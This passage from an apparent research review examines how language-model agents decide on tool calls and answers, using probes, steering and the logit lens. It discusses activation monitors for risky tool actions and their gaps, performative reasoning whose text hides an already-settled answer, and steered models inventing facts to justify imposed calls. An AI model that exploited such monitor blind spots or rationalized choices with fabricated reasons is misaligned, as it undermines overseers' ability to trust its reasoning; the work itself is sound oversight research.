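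Gong and colleagues traced most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt to the multilayer perceptrons in layers 20 to 23. They broke down these perceptrons' outputs with transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a perceptron using many features, few of which are active at once. Features that were more active on analysis prompts accounted for about twice as much of the difference as those more active on execution prompts. The largest group they identified mostly pushed the state away from a tool call. When they switched off the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360, the rate of tool calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random suppressing features from the same layers had no such effect.

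The five features accounted for only 8.8% of the distance between the two kinds of prompt along the vector, so a small step away from the analysis side was enough to produce many calls. In a larger intervention, the researchers swapped the outputs of all four perceptrons between paired prompts, which moved each state about three quarters of the way towards the other side. Analysis prompts then led to a call 95.0% of the time, but execution prompts still did so 93.0% of the time. Calling seems to stop only when the state is close to the analysis side, as expected if calling is the default.

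### The lens shows the choice too late

The same study compares when a probe, an intervention and the logit lens first detect the choice. For the lens, the researchers tracked the gap

gap(ℓ) = z_execution(ℓ) − z_analysis(ℓ)

where z(ℓ) is the average score that the lens gives the call marker after layer ℓ. At the end of the network, the gap is about 7.1. The layers in this table are numbered from 0 to 35:

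| Result in Qwen3-8B | Where |
|---|---|
| A probe separates execution from analysis requests with an AUC above 0.9 | after layer 1 |
| The vector controls every choice on held-out prompts | entering layer 24 |
| The lens gap exceeds 1 | after layer 27 |
| The lens gap reaches half its final size | after layer 29 |
| Perceptrons make their largest direct contributions to the marker's score | layers 33 to 35 |

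Changing the state as it enters layer 24 redirects the choice, but the network runs four more layers before the lens gap exceeds 1. An observer who waited for the lens to show a clear preference would therefore place the decision too late. In a separate test with a vector fitted to each layer, adding the vector already produced calls on 82.0% of analysis prompts at layer 22 and on all of them at layer 23. Layer 24 was the first tested layer at which subtracting the vector also stopped every call.

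The later layers help explain the delay. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the format template on execution prompts and raise the marker's score. Adding the vector at layer 24 on analysis prompts made these heads contribute about as much to the marker as they do on execution prompts. The layer-24 state therefore seems to encode the choice in a form that later layers convert into the marker. Intervening on those later layers can still change the outcome. Setting a single feature in layer 34 to its value from the execution prompt led to tool calls on 37.0% of analysis prompts.

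The probe has the opposite problem of predicting the choice too early. The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb determined the outcome, so a probe that detects the kind of verb at layer 1 also predicts the choice. The last position doesn't hold a state that reliably controls that choice until more than 20 layers later.

The delay may not occur in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching and the raw lens detected the answer to multiple-choice questions at the same layer. In five of the seven models that Gong and colleagues studied, the lens gap exceeded 1 before the layer they had chosen for the intervention. In Granite, the gap exceeded 1 at layer 16, and the intervention was at layer 35. This doesn't prove that the lens was early, because an intervention at an earlier layer might also have worked. The threshold of 1 is also arbitrary, and the gap measures how the marker's score differs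 between two prompts, not how it compares with the scores of other tokens in the same prompt.

Experiments on which tool a model calls offer another reason the lens can miss a choice. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the states from a few example requests for each tool and steered along the difference between two tools' averages. At the last layer, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of held-out cases, depending on the model. Steering so late could work just by raising the score of the tool's name, so they removed the part of each steering direction that lay along the output weights for the tools' names. On the three models studied in depth, steering at the best middle layer then kept 92–100% of its successes, but steering at the last layer succeeded in at most 2 of 210 cases.

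The logit lens uses the same output weights to score words, so it could largely miss a direction that changes the choice in the middle layers. Steering never switched the model between near-synonyms, such as tools for sending an email and sending a message. A text-only classifier identified the right tool from the request about as well as a readout of the model's state did, so only the steering showed that the model uses this information.

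### Needing a tool and deciding to call it

A monitor might also try to detect when an agent is about to skip a tool call it needs to make, or to take a dangerous action. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained two probes for this purpose on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and the other predicts whether the tool action's risk is low, medium or high. They averaged the state over the last 32 tokens before each action and converted it into sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to inspect than raw activations.

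The labels came from recorded tasks that specify the correct next action, so the probes did not learn to predict the model's own choice. The risk labels depended on keywords in the tools' names, with searching counted as low risk, writing a file as medium, and sending an email or deleting an account as high. The baselines in the following table come from the label counts in the tests with sparse features.

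| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need, sparse features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool need, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Always answering "tool needed" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Tool risk, sparse features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool risk, raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The tool-need probes clearly beat their baseline. The risk probes' accuracy of about 90% is less impressive because most actions are low-risk. With sparse features, the risk probes correctly identified 49 of 69 high-risk actions for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. The baseline would find none, but a monitor that relied on these probes would still miss almost a third of high-risk actions.

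Of the 20 most useful features for predicting tool need in GPT-OSS, 13 were in layer 23, the last layer Tatsat and Shater read. They take this as a sign that the model encodes its decision late. But as with the Sokoban agent, the layer where the decision is easiest to read need not be the one that most affects it. They also set important features to zero, but only in the probe's input, so this test shows which features the probe relies on and not whether the model uses them. In GPT-OSS, zeroing the top ten changed the probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases.

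Two of the paper's results suggest that the first probe detects the need for a tool rather than the decision to call one. GPT-OSS failed to make a call in 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about 75.5% of these missed calls, almost the same as the 74.0% it flagged among all steps that required a tool, so its output hardly depended on whether the model went on to make the call. This makes the probe useful for catching omissions, but a monitor would need a separate reading to predict whether the model was about to call the tool.

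The probe also did worse on another benchmark, BFCL, when used without retraining. It was correct on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. But the models' reported error rates imply that about 88% of those steps required a tool, so always answering "tool needed" would have done as well or better.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe for whether a model needs a tool and another for whether it calls one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By this definition, four models from the Qwen3 and Llama families made unnecessary tool calls or failed to make necessary ones in 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems. In the late layers at the last prompt position, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so the model's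 state there encoded needing a tool and calling one largely separately.

The researchers call this a gap between knowing and doing. The right angle between the two probe directions is weaker evidence for such a gap than it may seem, because two labels that often disagree tend to produce different directions anyway. The need probe may also be detecting features of the question, such as the length of a sum, rather than the model's recognition of its own limits. The probe is useful either way, since mismatches on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4% when the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to follow it.

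Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found the same separation between needing a tool and calling one on a wider range of tasks. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted tool need with an AUC of 0.89–0.96 in six models, yet one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Other experiments decode the model's own choice before its written reasoning begins, but a probe for tool need can't replace that measurement.

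### Deeper layers in later turns

An agent may make dozens of tool decisions in one task, and the layer at which it makes them may change along the way. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) examines how four models process research, programming and table tasks over several turns of reasoning, action and feedback. The models are GLM-4.5-Air, Minimax-M2 and two versions of Qwen3-30B.

Their first method was to skip a layer s from some position onward and measure how much the contribution of a later layer ℓ changed:

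E(s, ℓ) = max over positions of ‖C_ℓ − C′_ℓ‖ / ‖C_ℓ‖

Cui and Luo skipped individual layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking during a programming task and compared what later layers added to the residual stream with and without the skip. In the first turn, skipping a layer affected few later layers. By the fourth turn, the effects reached much of the network. Skipping middle and deep layers also changed the predictions for later tokens much more in the fourth turn than in the first. Cui and Luo found the same pattern in two further sets of tasks and in Minimax-M2.

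These results suggest that later turns use more and deeper layers, but the measure is biased toward that conclusion because it takes the largest effect at any position, and the context grows with each turn. If skipping a layer had a large effect at one position in a thousand, a context of 500 tokens would contain such a position about 39% of the time, and a context of 10,000 tokens would almost always contain one. The measure would rise even if the network processed each token in the same way. Comparing turns at an equal number of positions would reduce this problem, and adding irrelevant text to an early turn would help separate the effect of length from that of a more complex task.

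The second method looks at the direction of each layer's update. If u_ℓ is everything layer ℓ adds to the state h_ℓ, the measure is their cosine similarity:

S(ℓ) = (u_ℓ · h_ℓ) / (‖u_ℓ‖ ‖h_ℓ‖)

A positive value means the update strengthens what is already in the state, a negative value means the update works against it, and a value near zero means the update adds something in a new direction. In both Qwen models, the values were mostly positive and steady in the first turn. By the fifth turn, they switched sign often, especially in the middle and deep layers. Cui and Luo interpret this as the model repeatedly correcting its internal state. But a negative value doesn't show what the layer removed. It could be a rejected action or just information about the previous word, so these sign changes are not evidence that the agent revised its plan.

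The third method estimates effective depth, the point in the network by which most of the work is complete. The researchers calculated it in three ways. One finds the last lasting switch from negative to positive updates. The other two apply the logit lens and find where its predictions become similar to the final ones, by KL divergence or by overlap among the five most probable tokens. The table gives the ranges across the three kinds of task, as a percentage of the network's depth:

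| Model | Update direction | Lens, KL divergence | Lens, top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 40–42% | 92–94% | 94–96% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 40–42% | 92–94% | 94–98% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 28–74% | 67–78% | 78–89% |
| Minimax-M2 | 26–47% | 89–94% | 100% |

Cui and Luo conclude that Qwen and Minimax form the general direction of an output early and refine it in the deep layers. But they used the logit lens without correcting for representation drift, so some of the apparent refinement may be a change of encoding, as in Qwen3-8B, where the lens detected the tool-call choice late. The results also compare kinds of task rather than turns within a task, so they don't show that effective depth increases as a task goes on. GLM's update measure ranges from 28% for research to 74% for programming and tables, which is another reason not to reuse a layer chosen in one setting in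 another.

The evidence for deeper processing in later turns therefore comes mainly from layer skipping in Qwen and Minimax. Minimax also generated the full task records, including the reasoning and actions, so Qwen was processing another model's decisions rather than making its own.

Even so, the results give reason to doubt that the layer that decides tool calls on short prompts will also decide them throughout a task. A change in the decision layer might explain why the tool-call vector from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B suppressed every call on short coding prompts but only 36.7% in long conversations. The vector may also have been too weak in the long conversations, or pointed in a slightly wrong direction. Repeating the patching at every layer in successive turns of the same conversation would show whether the decision layer had changed.

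## Reasoning models: deciding before, during or after the written reasoning

A reasoning model may write several hundred tokens before it calls a tool or gives an answer. A reading taken at the end of the prompt can still predict the action, and should do so reliably if the model has already decided on it. Researchers have looked for such early decisions in tool calls, multiple-choice questions and maths problems, with conflicting results.

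### Tool calls predicted before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the open reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. Some requests needed one of the available tools. In others, no tool was suitable or the user had left out a necessary detail. They recorded whether the model called a tool after its reasoning, then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position to predict this from the model's state at that point.

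Just before the first reasoning token, the probes had an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. In more than 80% of runs, the probes before and after the reasoning predicted the same choice.

The dip doesn't show that the models became undecided. A state in the middle of a sentence has to help produce the next word, and later tokens can still retrieve information about the choice from the prompt through attention.

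The high AUC before the reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers don't report a text-only baseline. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the wording alone suggests that the model won't call it. Also, the BFCL requests that need a tool come from a different collection than those that don't, so a probe could score well by telling the collections apart.

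To test whether the models use this information, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector much like the tool-call vector for Qwen3-8B, but used states from just before the reasoning. They added or subtracted it on 100 held-out requests per direction. The table shows the share of choices that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model | When2Call, calls suppressed | When2Call, calls added | BFCL, calls suppressed | BFCL, calls added |
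|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7–79%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on the disturbance it causes.

However, the researchers applied the vector throughout the prompt and the reasoning, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the choice, but not that the model had made the choice by the end of the prompt. Steering also changed more of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning than without it, which suggests that some of the effect came from changing the model's written reasoning.

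The steered model's written reasoning often justified the new choice. When asked to play "Baby Shark", the steered Qwen model set the volume to 100 and presented this as what the user wanted. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the 62 tool calls that steering added on When2Call. They judged that the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call in 53 of those, and had noted an obstacle and dismissed it in the other five. A model can therefore rationalize a choice that researchers impose, but these results don't show how often models rationalize their choices in ordinary runs.

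### A decision that becomes readable at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found nearly the opposite in a different task, in which an assistant follows a conversation between several people and must decide whether to speak. They compared Qwen3-8B, which reasoned before each decision, with a copy fine-tuned to give its decision immediately.

| What the probe reads | AUC for the decision | Text-only baseline |
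|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, before its reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning model, after its reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Direct classifier, at the end of the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The AUC was still only 0.64–0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, so the decision became readable somewhere in the last quarter. This timing is approximate because it is based on 196 examples and so few positions.

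The direct classifier's high score is unsurprising, since it produces its decision at the end of the prompt. The reasoning model's score after its reasoning has a similar weakness, because the probe may be picking up a conclusion the model has already written down. The low score before the reasoning is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the model was undecided. Mendi and Bent read one token at a time, and they did find a modest early signal beyond the text baseline when they used full conversations instead of the short reconstructed ones used for the table.

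Mendi and Bent improve on the tool-call study mainly in their controls. Most examples where the assistant should speak came from constructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe trained on the mixture could learn to recognize the source. When they compared examples within one kind of scenario, the early AUC fell close to the text baseline. The early tool-call probes might also lose some accuracy under a similar comparison.

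Mendi and Bent also tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting it off partway changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without its normal reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke almost every time, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. When it reasoned first, it spoke at 23.2% of those moments. Much of the effect of cutting the reasoning therefore came from disrupting its format. The content still had a modest influence, because the first half of the real reasoning produced decisions closer to the usual ones than filler did.

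### Three readouts in *Reasoning Theater*

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of early answers, and it uses much larger models. It followed DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B as they reasoned through four-option questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

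They predicted each model's final answer from the reasoning so far in three ways. One was forced answering. Another was a text monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the partial reasoning and named the answer it pointed to, or said that it was too early to tell. The third was an attention probe, which combines the states at all tokens so far instead of reading just one. In its simplest form, it computes

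a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

scores = W Σ_t a_t h_t

Here h_t is the state at token t in a chosen layer, and q and W are learned. The weights a_t let the probe emphasize the few tokens that carry information about the answer.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of probe. On R1's MMLU runs, averaged over all positions, the attention probe predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy. A linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, which is about chance. R1's answer is apparently not in a readable form at every token, so a single-token probe's failure in the middle of the reasoning is poor evidence that the model has no answer yet.

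On MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text monitor could identify an answer. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of an answer but its text doesn't reveal this. On GPQA, the accuracy of the three readouts rose at more similar rates. The researchers divided each run into twentieths and compared how fast each readout's accuracy rose. The figures below are the average difference in slope.

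| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is extreme for R1 and about twofold for GPT-OSS. But a value near zero means only that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same rate. If the probe's accuracy rose from 40% to 90% while the monitor's rose from 10% to 60%, the measure would be zero, even though the probe was 30 points ahead throughout.

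The comparison with the monitor also favours the probe on easy questions, because the monitor had instructions not to solve them itself. A capable reader who ignored the reasoning and answered the question would often match R1's final answer on MMLU, because R1 is usually right. Part of the gap therefore reflects how predictable the answers are. The attention probe is too simple to work out the answers itself, so R1's states must contain them early, but this doesn't rule out further reasoning changing them.

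Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show that a model can change its answer even when that answer was almost perfectly predictable before it began reasoning. They tested five smaller instruction-tuned models on yes/no tasks. At the end of the prompt, before any written reasoning, linear probes predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.988 or more on questions about anachronisms, but only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the most. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on the anachronism questions with a misleading version, every model changed its answer in more than half of the cases.

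### Backtracking and shifts in confidence

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". If these were mere habit, they should be as common when the model is already sure of its answer as when it is unsure. To check this, Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU runs in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that.

R1's runs with steady high confidence contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracks per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in its other runs. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, 0.053 against 0.096. Expressed changes of mind are thus more common when the probe's confidence is lower or less steady. But the rates don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in confidence. If all of R1's runs were equally long,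 about a quarter of them would occur in the runs with steady high confidence.

Matching individual phrases with individual shifts worked less well. The researchers counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, and looked for written reconsiderations within ten steps. In R1's MMLU runs, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as otherwise, but this didn't hold on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results changed substantially with other window lengths and thresholds.

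In some runs, the text and the probe's prediction change together. On a question about printing an item in Python 3, R1's probe came to predict the Python 2 answer with about 90% confidence. At step 38, the model wrote that the versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to another answer. A monitor could treat the word "wait" as a reason to look more closely at a run, but not as a way to pinpoint the tokens between which the answer changed.

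### One position, two predictions

A high probe score for an answer doesn't always mean the model has decided on it. Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its state must encode that name. If that candidate turns out to be the final answer, a probe for the final answer will predict it correctly even if the model hasn't decided yet.

The puzzle experiment that Han and colleagues ran on Qwen3.5-4B, described earlier, separates the two by comparing probes for the wrong candidate about to be named (M) and for the final answer (F). With K candidates, a guess at F is right with probability 1/K. M can't be the correct candidate, so its fair baseline is 1/(K − 1). After subtracting these baselines, averaged over puzzles, the difference is

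(accuracy for M − baseline for M) − (accuracy for F − baseline for F)

= (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The result was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240. In the Qwen model, the result held at every layer tested from layer 20 on.

The final-answer probe might have been too weak. To check this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to the states and retrained the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy rose from 0.221 to 0.975 with the full vector, 0.317 with a tenth and 0.249 with a thirtieth. If the model had stored its answer in this form at even a thirtieth of the full strength, the probe should have scored above 0.221. The model could still have stored the answer in some other form.

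The order reversed for Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled on MMLU questions. This time the probes combined all tokens so far, as in *Reasoning Theater*. At positions where the next option the model would mention differed from its final answer, the next-option probe beat its baseline by 23 percentage points, and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%.

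Neither result settles when a model decides. The puzzle probes read a single token, so they would have missed a final answer stored at earlier positions. Single-token probes also failed on R1, where an attention probe showed that the answer was present. On MMLU, the final answer was easier to predict than the next option because it stays the same through a whole run while the next option keeps changing. Even the best fixed guess for each question would match the next option only 57.7% of the time. We would also expect a stable forecast of the final answer if the model merely leaned towards one option and seldom switched.

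The two experiments differ in too many ways to show what caused the reversal, and steering didn't explain it either. As a check on the steering method, Han and colleagues pushed the model's state towards a different candidate at the point where it writes its answer, and this changed none of 400 answers. Since the method failed where it should have worked most easily, its results elsewhere are uninformative.

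### A sharp commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoided probes at first and used forced answering after every sentence of the reasoning. Let p_i be the model's confidence in the answer it gives after sentence i, measured on the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = argmax_i (p_i − p_(i−1))

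In gpt-oss-20b's maths runs, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually appeared abruptly. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task, coming after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

This boundary is a plausible commitment point because, after it, confidence stayed high and forced answers almost always matched the final one. Being the steepest step in the curve would not be enough evidence, since any rising curve has one. The same caveat applies to the hard decision layer for multiple-choice answers. Before the boundary, some runs gave one or more other answers with high confidence and later dropped them. These runs were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

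Scalena and colleagues left out every run in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every run in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This selection guaranteed a large rise in confidence and excluded many answers that were already settled at the end of the prompt, so the study can't be used to estimate how often models decide before they reason.

The researchers also tested whether text after the boundary matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they instead altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%, but it could still read the intact earlier text, which was enough to produce the answer by itself. Altering half the later numbers changed the answer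 in 28% of runs, so the later reasoning did affect the answer. These tasks each have one final answer, whereas the grid-world agent in the next section has to choose again at every move.

### When the interrupted answer differs from the final one

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) showed in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that a forced answer can differ sharply from the one the model would have reached if left alone. They took 90 points at which a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already had the right answer to a maths problem, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning announcing an error and giving a wrong answer.

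The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A monitor that relied on forced answers would have recorded a change of mind and then a recovery in many of these runs, even though final accuracy barely changed.

In Dalton's addition experiments, by contrast, models could often give the correct sum at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Their forced answers then became less accurate during the reasoning and settled on the correct sum only late in the text.

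A better test of commitment is to cut the reasoning at some point, generate many continuations from there and count how many end with the original answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) applied this to puzzles with several valid solutions. The typical share of matching continuations first reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the version of the puzzle. The share rose by 11 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and 44 in Qwen3-1.7B around when the model first tried out a solution.

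For gpt-oss-20b, this looks more gradual than the jump that Scalena and colleagues found in the same model. The tasks and the measures both differ. Forced answering may show a sudden jump when the model first has a complete answer, even if it would often abandon that answer later.

### Stopping the reasoning early

If a model has its answer long before it stops writing, a system can save tokens by cutting the reasoning short. For R1 on MMLU, Boppana and colleagues stopped as soon as the attention probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and saved 50%. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%.)

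Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to recognize sentences after which the model, if forced to answer, would already give its final answer. On gpt-oss-20b's maths problems, stopping at the first sentence the probe flagged saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Stopping after five flagged sentences in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Probes trained on maths also worked on logic puzzles, but they saved only 6% of the tokens there, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

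Whether stopping improves accuracy depends on two probabilities at the same point:

gain from stopping = P(current answer is right) − P(final answer will be right)

Suppose two runs each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping now would raise the chance of a right answer in the first run and lower it in the second. A probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be right can't distinguish the two runs.

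Zhou and colleagues found little room to improve accuracy. They identified 379 points at which the 1.5B model had just reached a right answer and generated four continuations from each. In 348 cases, all four kept the answer, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. An ideal rule with access to the right answers would have saved 39% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, and by 2.5 points in a 7B model. None of the practical rules they tested improved accuracy while saving tokens.

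They also explain why longer reasoning can look harmful when it isn't. Among the 1.5B model's runs still going at each length, accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy in the runs that continued rose by 8.5 points over that range, but the runs on easier problems had finished, mostly with right answers, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. A curve of confidence against reasoning length can mislead in the same way unless it follows the same runs throughout.

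### Controls for a claim of early commitment

Suppose a probe at the end of the prompt predicts, with an AUC of 0.95, whether an agent will delete a file after 500 tokens of reasoning. Researchers would need to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the agent has already decided.

The prediction should first beat a text-only classifier on requests of the same kind, as in *Why2Speak*. The label should be the action the agent actually takes, even when it makes a mistake, so that the probe can't succeed by identifying the correct action. Researchers should choose the layer without looking at the test data.

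When a probe reads the final action during the reasoning, a second probe at the same position should predict the option the agent is about to mention. The final action should still be readable when it differs from that option. Han and colleagues also recommend testing with shuffled labels, readings at unrelated positions and planted signals. If a probe finds nothing, the planted signals help show whether it could have detected a signal. Any negative result from a single-token probe should also be confirmed with an attention probe.

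These checks concern only what a probe can decode. To test whether the action is settled, researchers should run the agent to completion many times from the same point and count how often it still deletes the file. Some of those continuations should include a reason to reconsider, such as a note that the file has no backup. If the agent deletes the file in 95% of ordinary continuations but stops when it reads the note, it had a strong tendency to delete the file but had not made a fixed decision.

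The last requirement is to intervene only at the moment of the supposed decision. Researchers would change the model's state at the end of the prompt, leave every later token alone and see whether the final action changes more often than with random or unrelated directions. Esakkiraja and colleagues instead kept steering throughout the reasoning, and Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including those of the answer. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, probes could predict the answer to some extent, but steering rarely changed it.

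## A grid-world agent: changes of mind on the way to each move

An agent moving through a grid has to choose a move at every step. If a program can compute the best move from every position, researchers can tell whether a change of preference improved or worsened the choice. Two related studies from 2026 use gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as such an agent.

### A fresh decision at every step

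The model sees the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and its own position. It writes out its reasoning and then outputs a move (up, down, left or right). In the harder version, it must pick up a key to pass a locked door on the way to the goal. The prompt shows the current grid but no record of earlier moves, so the model decides each move afresh. The grid doesn't change while the model reasons, so any change of preference in that time is a revision between tokens.

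In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) first checked that the model can do the task. In grids with a key and a door, it reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still collected the now useless key in 17% of runs.

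### Ten moves decoded at once

Arghal and colleagues looked for plans using grids without keys or doors, from 7 to 15 cells wide. They recorded the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, for the three tokens just before the reasoning and the three just after it. The network has 24 layers, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They then trained a small transformer on 3,000 runs to predict the agent's next ten moves from these activations.

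The decoder predicts all ten moves at once. If it predicted them one by one, with its earlier predictions as input, it might continue "right, right" with another "right" just because routes tend to run straight. The route would then look coherent even if the model's activations contained only the first move.

The table shows how often the first few predicted moves were all correct in 300 test runs.

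| Moves that must all be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model from longer plans to the next move. But random guessing is a very weak baseline for several moves in a row. If the agent went in each direction equally often and repeated its previous move 70% of the time (an invented figure), a decoder that always predicted "right" four times would be correct about 9% of the time. The decoder may also do some of the planning itself. Other probes located the agent and the goal from the same activations to within about two cells on average, and a four-layer transformer could turn those two positions into a rough route.

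Each move comes from a separate round of reasoning, so the agent can't be following a stored plan from one move to the next either. At best, the decoder shows the route the model would tend to take from its current position.

The decoder is only 53.9% accurate at the end of the reasoning, even though the model has normally settled on its move by then, as the forced answers described below show. Its low accuracy before the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model was undecided then. Some of the rise from 40.3% may come from decoding closer to the output, an effect Han and colleagues found in their puzzle experiments.

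### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked whether the agent's moves fit what it seems to know. They used a single 9×9 grid with a key and a door. The grid has 39 cells the agent can stand on and 142 states, each a combination of the agent's position and the status of the key and door.

Probes at layers 7, 15 and 23 estimated the probability of each state, which the researchers treat as the agent's belief. They also inferred a value for each state from the moves the agent chose, on the assumption that it tends to move towards states it values. The belief-action gap is the expected value the agent gives up by making its move instead of the best single move under that belief:

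R = max_a′ E[g(s after a′)] − E[g(s after a)]

Here a is the agent's move, a′ ranges over all four moves, g is the inferred value of a state, and E is the average over states s, weighted by the belief. In the paper's illustration, the agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although going up has an expected value of 3.95, a gap of 1.48.

The probes read the state less accurately after the model reasoned. On states held out from training, they identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, where chance is 2.6%. Accuracy for whether the agent held the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. Averaged over 3,194 decisions, the gap nevertheless shrank from 0.467, when the researchers forced the model to move immediately, to 0.268 after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making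 the beliefs more precise.

The vaguer belief may partly explain the smaller gap. Suppose "up" is worth 1 more than "right" in the top corridor and 1 less in the bottom corridor. If the probes place the agent firmly in the top corridor and it goes right, the gap is 1. If they give each corridor 50%, the two moves have the same expected value and the gap is 0, although the agent has made the same move. Comparing the agent's move with the best move in each possible state, and then averaging, avoids this problem. On the held-out states, this measure barely fell, from 0.700 to 0.670.

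The inferred values are also unreliable. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four moves to choose from. Since the researchers fitted the values to the agent's moves, a better fit alone tends to shrink the gap.

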